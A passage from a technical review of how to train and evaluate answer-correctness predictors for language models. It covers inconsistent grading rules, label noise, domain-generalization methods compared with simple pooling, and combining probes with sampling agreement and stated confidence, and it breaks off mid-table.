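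These results suggest that the training mix strongly affects how often a model declines, and that the model may need less than an even split. They don't transfer directly to correctness predictors. A refusal is a decision with a built-in cutoff, so changing the mix could shift the cutoff without improving the model's ability to tell which questions it can answer. An experiment on predictors would need to train three versions on the same number of answers, one with correct answers at their natural rates, one balanced overall, and one balanced within each domain. It would then need to test each version on a domain left out of training, before and after correcting the probabilities.

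## Correctness labels that mean different things in different datasets

"Correct" often means different things in different datasets, but balancing a mixture assumes that it means the same thing in all of them. Some datasets use a program to compare strings, others use the number of shared words, and others use a language model to judge each answer.

### One answer under six grading rules

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The dataset's reference answer is "1813", and the model replies in a 12-word sentence that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. Most people would accept this answer, but common grading rules give it different labels.

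| Grading rule | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The strings differ | incorrect |
| ROUGE-L F1, cutoff 0.3 | Score of 0.15 | incorrect |
| ROUGE-L recall, cutoff 1 | The answer contains the whole reference | correct |
| Model judge: does the reference support every claim? | "1813" doesn't mention Austen | incorrect |
| Model judge: is every claim true? | No false claim | correct |
| Multiple-choice parser | No option letter | incorrect |

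ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Here that sequence is the single word "1813", which is one of the answer's 12 words (precision 1/12) and the whole of the reference (recall 1). F1 combines the two into 2/13, or about 0.15. With a one-word reference and a cutoff of 0.3, any answer longer than five words fails. Some papers use a cutoff of 0.5, which lowers the limit to three words.

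The last row assumes a multiple-choice question that the model had to answer with a letter. Graders differ in how they treat replies they can't parse. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) labels such replies incorrect and trains its probes on those labels. Multiple-choice grading can also be too generous, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time.

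A predictor trained on a mixture of datasets can lower its loss by learning these grading rules. If one dataset uses ROUGE and another uses a judge, long answers will be marked wrong far more often in the first. A fine-tuned predictor could identify the first dataset from the format of its questions and penalize length only there. A linear probe is less flexible, but it could still learn a general penalty for length and a lower starting score for the strictly graded dataset. Like the correct-answer rates in the previous section, these cues improve predictions on the training datasets but may lead to wrong predictions on a new one.

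### What a strict grader does to confidence

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers in some dataset are truly correct, and that the grader rejects 20% of the correct answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The observed correct-answer rate is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.566,

or 56.6%. The same arithmetic applies to single answers. If an answer has a true probability p of being correct, the grader will accept it with probability 0.02 + 0.78p, and a predictor trained on these labels learns that number.

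We can pool this dataset with an equally large one that has perfect labels and the same spread of easy and hard questions. A predictor trained on both learns a different scale for each dataset if it can tell them apart, and the average of the two scales if it can't.

| True probability | Score, well-graded dataset | Score, badly graded dataset | Score if it can't tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
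| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On a new dataset, the predictor's confidence will depend on which training dataset the questions resemble. If they resemble the badly graded one, scores never exceed 0.80, even for answers that are certain to be right. As with Paganelli and colleagues' translated problems, a single recalibration curve can't correct the scores for both kinds of question.

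Balancing gives extra weight to grading mistakes, which matters more when the grader is strict. In a dataset where 90% of answers are truly correct, the same grader would wrongly reject 18% of all answers and rightly reject 9.8%. Nearly two-thirds of the answers labeled "incorrect" would be correct.

### When the ranking survives

Within the badly graded dataset, the score 0.02 + 0.78p rises with p, so the ranking of answers stays the same. The ranking can change when answers from both datasets are ranked together. For example, an answer with a true probability of 0.90 in the badly graded dataset scores 0.72, below an answer with a true probability of 0.75 in the well-graded one.

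Bad labels in the test data also lower the measured AUROC. In the example, 99% of the accepted answers are truly correct, as are 32% of the rejected ones. If the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with the predictor's scores, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (0.99 − 0.32) × (true AUROC − 0.5),

so a true AUROC of 0.80 shows up as 0.70. Every predictor loses the same proportion of its advantage over chance, which means the best one still comes first. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that this kind of error leaves comparisons fair, while errors that correlate with the scores can favor one method over another.

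Length is a common cause of correlated errors. Suppose half the correct answers are long, and the grader rejects 40% of those and none of the short ones. It still rejects 20% of correct answers overall. But a long answer with a 0.90 probability of being correct has a 0.54 probability of being labeled correct, while a short one with a 0.60 probability of being correct has a 0.61 probability of being labeled correct. A predictor that follows the labels will therefore rank the two answers in the wrong order.

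Some confidence signals favor short answers. The probability of a whole answer, for example, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has probability 0.9, a three-token answer has probability 0.73 and a twelve-token answer has probability 0.28. ROUGE F1 also favors short answers, so using it to label correctness makes this signal look better than it is.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods on four datasets and four models, grading the answers in seven ways. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length alone was competitive with the other methods under word-overlap grading but came last under language-model judges. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed with them more than the other graders did.

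### ROUGE and a model judge on the same answers

Janiak and colleagues graded the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cutoff of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the question-answering datasets NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table shows the share of answers graded correct for two of the four combinations of model and prompt.

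| Dataset | Mistral, no examples in prompt: ROUGE | Judge | Llama, five examples in prompt: ROUGE | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 7.8% | 39.0% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| TriviaQA | 29.0% | 64.8% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| SQuAD | 5.8% | 25.3% | 22.0% | 18.3% |

ROUGE gives a rate 36 points lower than the judge does on Mistral's TriviaQA answers, but a slightly higher one on Llama's SQuAD answers. The examples in the prompt show the model how short an answer should be, which probably explains much of the difference. A grader's error rate therefore depends on the dataset, model and prompt together, so a developer can't look it up once and reuse it for other combinations.

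The choice of grader also changed how well the detectors scored. One detector uses perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own words a low probability. For Mistral on NQ-Open without examples, the perplexity detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but dividing by the higher score gives 31%. The AUROC fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, for semantic entropy, which checks whether several sampled answers agree in meaning.

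For Mistral without examples, answer length alone had an average AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE labels and 0.644 with the judge's labels. A predictor trained on those ROUGE labels could therefore do very well in-domain by measuring length. In another test, the researchers lengthened the answers by repeating their sentences, which added no information but raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Human graders mostly agreed with the judge. Three people graded each of 200 Mistral answers from NQ-Open, selected with a focus on cases where the judge and ROUGE disagreed. The judge's F1 against the human labels was 0.832, and ROUGE's was 0.565. Because the sample overrepresents disputed answers, these figures don't show how often either method errs on ordinary ones.

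The judge also marked refusals as incorrect. Llama declined to answer 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt contained examples, while Mistral declined two of 3,842 TriviaQA questions without examples. Refusals are easy to recognize, and a predictor could learn to do this, which would help it much more on Llama's SQuAD answers than on Mistral's TriviaQA answers.

### Supported by the reference, or true

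A model judge's labels depend on what the prompt tells it to check. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination if any claim contradicts the reference or any specific detail, such as a name or date, is false.

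The two criteria give different labels when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference omits, such as Austen's name in the earlier example. If the model had credited Emily Brontë instead, the answer would fail both criteria despite its correct date, but still pass under ROUGE-L recall.

To measure the difference, the researchers took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA and had three small models answer each one. One person graded all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second graded 300 of them, and the two agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81). Seven model judges then graded the same answers under different prompts. These are four of the results, with the counts of judging errors worked out from the paper's error tables and hallucination rates:

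| Judge | Answers from | Prompt | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral 7B | Faithfulness | 144 of 147 | 0 of 153 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mistral 7B | Factual correctness | 40 of 147 | 17 of 153 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness | 70 of 166 | 3 of 134 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Factual correctness | 2 of 147 | 117 of 153 |

GPT-5-mini's errors were as lopsided as those in the worked example, but its rejection rate was twice as high. Llama 3 8B erred in the opposite direction. If a developer mixed labels from these two judges, GPT-5-mini's labels would train a predictor to be underconfident, while Llama 3 8B's would train it to be overconfident.

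A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4 was the most affected by the faithfulness prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 correct Mistral answers with that prompt and 24 with the other prompt. A separate comparison using GPT-5-mini found that the criterion caused the improvement, since changing the prompts' length had no detectable effect.

The researchers also removed the extra material from answers that a judge had graded for faithfulness. The judge then rejected 23.2% of the correct answers, down from 52.9%, so the extra material had caused more than half of the wrong rejections.

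ROUGE-L's errors depended on the cutoff. The cutoffs that agreed best with the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5. At these low cutoffs, its errors were mostly wrong answers marked as correct.

### Training on noisy labels

Unlike the experiments so far, which used different labels to test predictors, Srey and colleagues changed the training labels and kept the test labels fixed. They trained probes for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, taking the labels from ROUGE, AlignScore (a trained model that scores how well two texts agree) or a Gemini judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC. The researchers treated the judge's labels as ground truth, so they probably also used them for testing, which would favor those probes.

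They also had a person grade 100 answers per dataset. The table shows how often each method agreed.

| Labels from | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 85% | 55% | 95% |
| AlignScore | 87% | 60% | 95% |
| Gemini judge | 98% | 94% | 97% |

So even a single grading rule with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 can be nearly reliable on one dataset and little better than chance on another.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared four kinds of label noise in training data. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, tests whether answers are faithful to a retrieved document. They replaced careful human labels with labels from a model judge, with the labels of annotators who disagreed with the final verdict, with a random selection of those dissenting labels, or with random flips. The paper reports 15% noise in every case, but it also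 gives the judge's accuracy as 74.9%, which implies about 25% noise for the judge's labels.

A fine-tuned Mistral 7B detector scored an F1 of 0.663 after training on the clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 after training on the noisy ones. The loss was small, and the kind of noise made little difference. But the researchers chose the detector's cutoff to maximize F1, so the result doesn't show whether its probabilities became less accurate. If every score had changed from p to 0.02 + 0.78p, the F1 would have been the same.

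The similar results for random and non-random noise are also weak evidence about real grading errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) treats errors from automatic labeling rules as more realistic than random flips because the rules' errors cluster in certain kinds of example. ROUGE makes this kind of error when it rejects long answers.

This evidence concerns noisy labels in general. None of these experiments trained one predictor on consistently graded datasets and another on the same answers with inconsistent grades, so how much inconsistent grading harms a predictor trained on a mixture remains unmeasured. Srey and colleagues came closest. They pooled about 7,000 answers from seven datasets, using a judge to label three and answer parsing to label the other four. They then tested their probes on claims from long texts, graded by a different judge, GPT-5.4-Mini,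 under a stricter rule that counted uncertain or partly supported claims as incorrect. But they had no consistently graded version for comparison, and the test claims differed from the training answers in text format as well as grader.

### Repairing the labels

The simplest remedy is to regrade every dataset with the same judge and criterion. This removes differences caused by the grading rule, and for short answers the evidence above supports using a judge with a factual-correctness prompt. The judge's error rate can still differ between datasets. Srey and colleagues' Gemini judge agreed closely with people on short answers, but it marked every claim about books in the human-checked sample as true.

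Human checks of each dataset can measure the remaining errors. If the grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones, then

true rate = (observed rate − w) / (1 − r − w).

In the worked example, this gives (0.566 − 0.02)/0.78, or 70%. A developer can also account for the label errors during training, using a loss that compares each label with w + (1 − r − w)p, where r and w are set separately for each dataset. The predictor's output p then has the same meaning in every dataset.

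Both corrections assume that the grader makes errors equally often on all correct answers and equally often on all wrong ones, which isn't true of a grader that penalizes length. They also need a fairly large sample. Among 100 checked answers, about 70 would be correct, so the estimate of r would have a standard error of about five points. If r is between 15% and 25%, the estimated true rate is between 66% and 75%. Human checkers also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues' trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed, though they had to check answers against long documents.

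Another option is to drop answers on which two graders disagree, but this can strengthen the length cue. For example, if ROUGE marks every long answer wrong and the judge grades them all correctly, the two will disagree only on the long answers that are correct. Dropping those leaves only wrong long answers, so a predictor can learn that long answers are wrong.

Dropping answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagree can also remove most of the correct ones. On NQ-Open, ROUGE labeled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, and the judge labeled 39.0% correct. At most 11% of the answers left after dropping disagreements would be labeled correct, so the predictor would learn a much lower correct-answer rate than people or the judge would give.

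Regrading every answer with one judge could also inflate a predictor's results if the predictor makes the same mistakes as the judge. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could happen when the same language model grades the answers and produces the confidence scores. The risk is greatest for predictors such as P(True) and verbalized confidence, because they are also a language model's judgments.

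Chen and colleagues' results show how large the inflation can be. One of their detectors, which used the judge's prompt with three solved examples added, had an F1 of 0.692 on the human labels and 0.929 on the judge's labels. The fine-tuned Mistral detector, trained on clean labels, scored 0.663 and 0.708. Switching from human labels to the judge's labels widened the gap between the two detectors from 0.03 to 0.22.

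## Domain-generalization algorithms against simple pooling

Domain-generalization algorithms train on several labeled domains and aim for a predictor that works on a new one without seeing any data from it. Unlike pooling, they use information about which domain each graded answer came from. Most of these algorithms come from computer vision, where careful tests found little or no advantage over pooling. Almost nobody has run the same test on correctness predictors.

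### What each algorithm minimizes

Let L₁, L₂, …, L_D be a probe's average cross-entropy loss on each of D training domains. If the domains are equally large, pooling minimizes

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_D) / D.

Machine-learning papers call this empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A low average can hide a high loss on one domain.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest loss instead:

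max(L₁, L₂, …, L_D).

Group DRO raises the weight of whichever domains currently have high losses. If a correctness probe has a loss of 0.3 on trivia and 0.6 on mathematics, training will concentrate on mathematics. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that group DRO can't protect a group that is absent from training, and that small groups give noisy loss estimates.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Suppose long answers are usually wrong in one dataset but no worse than short ones in another. The best weight for length then differs between the two datasets, so IRM penalizes the use of length in the probe, even if using it would lower the average loss.

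The exact condition is hard to optimize, so the usual version adds a penalty to the pooled loss. If the probe gives an answer the log-odds s and the probability p, and the label is y, each domain's penalty is

(average of (p − y)s)².

The penalty for each training domain is the squared slope of that domain's loss with respect to a constant that multiplies all the scores, taken where the constant equals 1. It is zero when rescaling the scores wouldn't improve them. The penalty therefore favors a probe that temperature scaling would leave unchanged in every training domain, which is attractive for a predictor that tends to lose its calibration.

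But the IRM penalty doesn't stop a predictor from using the domain as a shortcut. A predictor that outputs only each domain's correct-answer rate, such as 0.9 for all trivia questions and 0.3 for all mathematics questions, has a penalty of zero.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty for differences between domains in the features' means μ and covariance matrices C:

pooled loss + λ × (sum over pairs of domains of ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖²).

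The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL needs features that training can change, so a linear probe would need a small trainable layer between the hidden states and the classifier. That layer would learn to remove the differences between trivia and mathematics, such as vocabulary and format.

### How CORAL can erase the signal

CORAL looks like a good remedy for the domain shortcut, but it can also remove the information the probe needs. Suppose a feature has an average of m₁ for correct answers and m₀ for incorrect ones, in every domain. If the correct-answer rates of two domains are r₁ and r₂, the feature's overall averages in those domains differ by

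(r₁ − r₂)(m₁ − m₀).

If a model answers 90% of trivia questions and 30% of mathematics questions correctly, a feature that averages 1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones will average 0.8 in trivia and −0.4 in mathematics. CORAL penalizes this gap of 1.2, although the feature works equally well in both domains. If the layer has no information that distinguishes the domains, it can close the gap only by making the average for correct answers (m₁) equal to the average for incorrect ones (m₀), which erases the signal.

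If the layer can distinguish the domains, it can subtract each domain's average instead. In trivia, correct answers then average 0.2 and incorrect answers average −1.8, with a midpoint of −0.8. In mathematics, the averages are 1.4 and −0.6, with a midpoint of 0.4, so one cutoff no longer works for both domains. On a new domain, the layer might shift the features by any amount.

Balancing correct and incorrect answers within each domain before training avoids the problem because it makes r₁ and r₂ equal. Another option is to align features separately for correct and incorrect answers.

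### How group DRO can favor bad labels

Group DRO doesn't distinguish between high loss caused by a poor probe and high loss caused by poor labels. Suppose two equally large domains share a feature that identifies correct answers perfectly, and the probe cannot separate the domains. One domain has perfect labels, but in the other the grader flips some labels at random. The table shows what the probe would output for a correct answer under each method.

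| Labels flipped in the bad domain | Lowest possible loss there | Pooling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When 20% of one domain's labels are flipped, its loss can't fall below 0.50, so it remains the worst domain and group DRO fits only that domain's labels. When 50% are flipped, group DRO outputs 0.5 for every answer. Pooling still ranks the answers perfectly, scoring correct ones 0.75 and incorrect ones 0.25.

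If the probe can distinguish the domains, group DRO does less damage, but it does little to keep improving the probe on the good domain once the loss there is below that of the bad one. A domain where the model gets half its answers right also has a higher starting loss than one where it gets 90% right (0.69 against 0.33 for a constant prediction), regardless of label quality. Comparing each domain's loss with that of a probe trained on that domain alone would largely correct for both effects.

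### The 2020 image benchmark

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared pooling with eight other algorithms on seven image-classification datasets. In one dataset, PACS, the domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Two others use rotated or colored handwritten digits. They trained each model on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested it on the one left out.

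Earlier papers had used different networks and tuning methods, so their results were hard to compare. Here every algorithm got the same networks and 20 random choices of settings for each test domain. The researchers repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They selected the best of the 20 settings in three ways. One used validation images from the training domains. Another was leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which hides each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the hidden ones. The last used validation images from the test domain itself, which a developer facing a truly new domain wouldn't have. These are the average accuracies in percent:

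| Settings selected on | Pooling | Group DRO | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Left-out training domains | 63.8 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| The test domain | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.2 | 69.1 |

None of the eight algorithms beat pooling by more than one point under any selection method. The choice of selection method made a bigger difference, up to five points for pooling.

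With settings selected on the training domains, group DRO and IRM scored lower than pooling on average, mostly because of DomainNet, where they scored 33.7% and 35.7% against pooling's 41.2%. On the other six datasets, they averaged within half a point of pooling.

IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a dataset of colored digits in which the relationship between color and label changes from domain to domain. IRM scored 70.2% there and pooling 58.5%, but both scored about 52% when the researchers selected settings on the training domains. IRM can ignore a misleading cue such as color, but it needed labels from the test domain to find settings that let it do this.

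Colored MNIST also accounts for about four-fifths of pooling's drop under leave-one-domain-out selection. The dataset has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves a single training domain. Someone with three graded datasets would have the same problem. With more domains, leave-one-domain-out selection is closer to the task the predictor will be used for.

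A new algorithm can easily look better than pooling if nobody has put the same effort into the pooled version. This lesson from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's image benchmark also applies to correctness probes. Their pooled networks beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where they scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit this partly to a larger network, more varied image distortions during training and careful tuning. The accuracy figures don't carry over to correctness probes, because the benchmark fine-tuned whole image networks and measured neither ranking nor calibration.

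### Hospitals, and where the error comes from

Medical data are a more realistic test because hospitals differ in their equipment and patients. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight algorithms, including pooling, on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions. None of the other seven consistently beat pooling on the X-rays.

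The team also added artificial shortcuts to the data, including a copy of the correct label that was wrong at a different rate in each domain. In the strongest version, the copy was wrong 0%, 10% and 20% of the time in the three training domains, but 90% of the time in the test domain. Some algorithms did slightly better than pooling on the intensive-care records, but only when the shortcut was strong. A correctness probe would face a similar problem if longer answers were more likely to be wrong in its training datasets but less likely to be wrong in a new one.

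The same paper summarizes results from WILDS, a benchmark that includes both text and images. In those results, neither IRM nor CORAL beat pooling on any of seven datasets, and both were more than ten points less accurate than pooling on images of tumor tissue.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, examined why the algorithms fail. They split a predictor's error on a new domain according to its cause:

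- The predictor may already do badly on its training domains.
- Its features may not separate the classes in the new domain, even for a classifier trained there.
- The features may separate the classes in each domain, but no single classifier works for all of them.
- A suitable classifier may exist, but training didn't find it.

Linear probes use fixed hidden states, so changing the training algorithm can reduce only the error on the training domains and the error from failing to find a shared classifier when one exists. It can't improve the features or create a shared classifier when none exists.

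One of their experiments closely resembles a linear probe. They froze the features of a pretrained image network and trained only a linear classifier to find tumors in tissue images from three hospitals. At a new hospital, the error rate was 7.7% with pooling, 7.8% with group DRO and 8.1% with IRM. They estimated that the lowest achievable error with these features was 6.2%, so little improvement was possible. Switching off weight decay, an ordinary setting that keeps weights small, reduced pooling's error to 7.0%.

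The frozen features mattered far more than the choice of training algorithm. A different network, trained from scratch with pooling, had an error rate of 28.7%. The architectures and pretraining also differed, so freezing may not explain all of the gap. Correctness probes may likewise benefit more from a better layer or language model than from a new training algorithm.

These tissue images have equal class shares in every hospital, and the analysis assumes this. That assumption is usually false for correctness data, so the algorithms could do worse on them than in this test.

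Selecting settings on one held-out domain is risky. Galstyan and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital. Averaging over several held-out domains should be more reliable, but the chosen settings can still favor domains that resemble the ones a developer already has.

### Tests on language models

Research on hallucination detection has mostly tried to improve transfer from a single dataset, without comparing the result with pooling.

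*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, which puts each statement inside a question, such as whether the statement accurately reflects the truth, and trains a probe on the hidden state at the end of that prompt. The prompt makes truth a more prominent part of the hidden state. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the cosine between the truth directions for cities and inventions rose from 0.25 to 0.85.

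Each probe was trained on one of six topics and tested on the other five. PRISM raised the average accuracy of a mass-mean probe from 55.7% to 75.2%, and that of SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states, from 65.6% to 77.4%. Asking the model directly gave 61.7% accuracy. Transfer to more complex statements was uneven. With PRISM, SAPLMA trained on positive statements reached 73.5% on negated ones but only 53.3% on statements joined by "or".

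They chose the prompt using labels from all six topics, including the test topics. This probably had little effect, because all ten candidate prompts improved the mass-mean probe, to between 69.3% and 77.5%, and the chosen one came third.

Liu and colleagues pooled 41 datasets and achieved a similar gain with the same language model and type of probe. They tested on new tasks, so the two results can't show which approach is better. A developer could also combine the approaches by using the PRISM prompt on every dataset in a mixture. Nobody seems to have tested how much either one adds to the other.

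In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) retested PRISM on six datasets that include trivia, mathematics and conversation. They trained on one dataset and tested on the other five. For Llama 3.1 8B, PRISM raised SAPLMA's average AUROC from 0.576 to 0.703, about the same as the 0.702 from InterrogateLLM, a method that needs no training.

The paper's own method, SpikeScore, reached 0.786. It continues the conversation for up to 20 turns with follow-up questions, scores every turn with a SAPLMA probe, and finds the sharpest jump in the scores. For three consecutive scores a, b and c, the jump is |a − 2b + c|. Scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 give 1.1, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 give 0. Because of the extra turns, SpikeScore needs much more computation than an ordinary probe. The main comparison includes no probe trained on several datasets, so it doesn't show whether SpikeScore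 would beat simple pooling.

*ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how hidden states change through the model. It reports a smaller average drop on new datasets than SAPLMA (8.6% against 10.2%), but it also trains on one dataset at a time. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found no clear advantage for elaborate detectors over simple linear probes.

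*TruthPrInt* (2025) is closer to CORAL. It aligns the hidden states of training and test domains to detect objects that vision-language models wrongly describe. But it uses data from the test domain, so it addresses domain adaptation, an easier problem than domain generalization.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo et al., 2026) is the closest direct test of invariance training. Its detector uses an IRM penalty and adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the domain from the detector's features while the detector learns features that make that prediction fail. The detector predicts whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, not whether the answer is correct.

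SIFT scored 0.72 on the paper's combined measure of robustness, compared with 0.71 for an ensemble of simpler detectors and 0.67 for the best single alternative. When SIFT and the ensemble judged the same share of cases, SIFT scored 0.64 and the ensemble 0.62, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers attribute more than 80% of the detectors' instability to random variation between training runs, so averaging several runs may provide most of the benefit of invariance training. The evidence is preliminary, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the ensemble combines four runs of one detector or four different detectors.

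### An experiment that would settle it

No study yet seems to have trained answer-correctness probes with pooling, group DRO, IRM and CORAL on the same graded answers and tested them on the same held-out domains.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a suitable starting point. Its benchmark's 17 datasets cover question answering, mathematics, code, summarization and other uses, and the same model judge labels the answers in all of them. People would still need to check a sample from each dataset.

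The test should leave out one whole task type at a time. Each algorithm should get the same number of tuning attempts, with settings selected using only the training domains. Researchers should run the comparison once with the natural rates of correct answers and once with correct and incorrect answers balanced within each domain, since CORAL in particular may need balancing. Adding the PRISM prompt to half the runs would show whether it helps beyond pooling.

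Each held-out dataset needs its own AUROC and Brier score, because merging datasets with different correct-answer rates can inflate AUROC. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a probe's AUROC was 0.924 on the merged answers of six models but averaged 0.896 when computed separately for each model.

If the image results are a guide, the differences will be about one point, so the experiment would need many runs. The fairest baseline would be the average of several pooled probes, because an algorithm that can't beat that isn't worth the extra tuning. The hidden states need to be extracted only once per prompt, and linear probes are quick to train, so most of the work would be checking the labels.

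## Combining probes, repeated sampling and stated confidence

A probe trained with a different algorithm still depends on the same hidden states. A predictor can also use other evidence, such as agreement among sampled answers or the model's stated confidence. If the probe learned a cue that works only in its training domains, these other signals may not have the same flaw.

### Why different errors help

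Suppose three signals each have an AUROC of 0.76 and their scores follow bell curves of equal width. If their errors are independent, adding the three scores gives an AUROC of 0.89. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the AUROC rises only to 0.81, and if they are identical, it stays at 0.76.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares the three signals in five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual questions and mathematics. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with the other two signals (a pooled rank correlation of 0.086), while probes and sampling agreed moderately in most cases. Some of that agreement is expected, because the probes were trained to predict whether ten sampled answers would differ in meaning, not whether an answer was correct.

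A low correlation helps only if the signal is informative, since pure noise is also uncorrelated with everything. Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals for 842 test questions, and the models answered 28% of these correctly. The table gives each signal's results after calibration. Resolution measures how much the share of correct answers varies between groups with different scores, so it is zero for a constant prediction.

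| Signal | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Always predicting 28% would give a Brier score of 0.202, so even stated confidence adds some information. But stated confidence depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 and then for one of five verbal labels, the two sets of replies had a correlation of only 0.126, and about 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher. A combined predictor fitted with one confidence prompt may therefore fail with another.

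### A logistic regression with three inputs

The simplest way to combine the signals is

p = σ(b + w₁ × probe + w₂ × agreement + w₃ × stated confidence),

where each input lies between 0 and 1. Graded answers determine the three weights and the offset b. With only four numbers to learn, a few hundred answers should be enough.

In an invented example, a developer trains a probe on trivia and uses it on legal questions. The probe fails there, scoring a right answer 0.30 and a wrong one 0.70. Nine of ten sampled answers agree with the right answer, but only three of ten agree with the wrong one.

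| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Agreement | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **Combined, weights 3, 3 and 1** | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| **Combined, weights 6, 1 and 0.5** | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Both combinations use an offset of −4. The first ranks the answers correctly despite the probe's error, but only partly corrects for it. If the probe had worked and scored the two answers 0.80 and 0.20, the same weights would have given 0.88 and 0.15.

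The second set of weights gives the most weight to the probe, so the combination repeats the probe's mistake. Logistic regression could easily learn such weights from trivia, where the probe is the best signal. The problem gets worse if the developer fits the weights on the same answers that trained the probe, because a probe with thousands of inputs can fit those answers almost perfectly.

A developer with several graded domains could avoid this by fitting the regression weights on the probe's leave-one-out scores. The weights would then reflect how reliable the probe is on unfamiliar questions.

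### Hidden states with token probabilities

*Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* tests a related combination on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It adds four or five "data-agnostic" features to the 4,096 numbers of one middle-layer hidden state. The features come from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, so they require neither repeated samples nor stated confidence.

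For multiple-choice questions, the features are the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. Sorting makes the features describe how concentrated the probabilities are, regardless of which letter the model picks. For short answers, the features are the average and maximum, across the answer's tokens, of both the chosen token's negative log-probability and the entropy over all possible tokens.

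The study used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and six datasets from three tasks:

- factual questions: MMLU and TriviaQA
- reading comprehension: RACE, which uses English exam passages, and SQuAD
- commonsense reasoning: SWAG, which asks what happens next in a scene, and Winogrande, which asks which noun fits an ambiguous sentence.

The first dataset in each pair is multiple choice and the second has short answers. The researchers trained on one or two datasets and tested on another with the same format. These are some of the AUROCs:

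| Trained on | Tested on | Llama 2, hidden states | Llama 2, hybrid | Mistral, hidden states | Mistral, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
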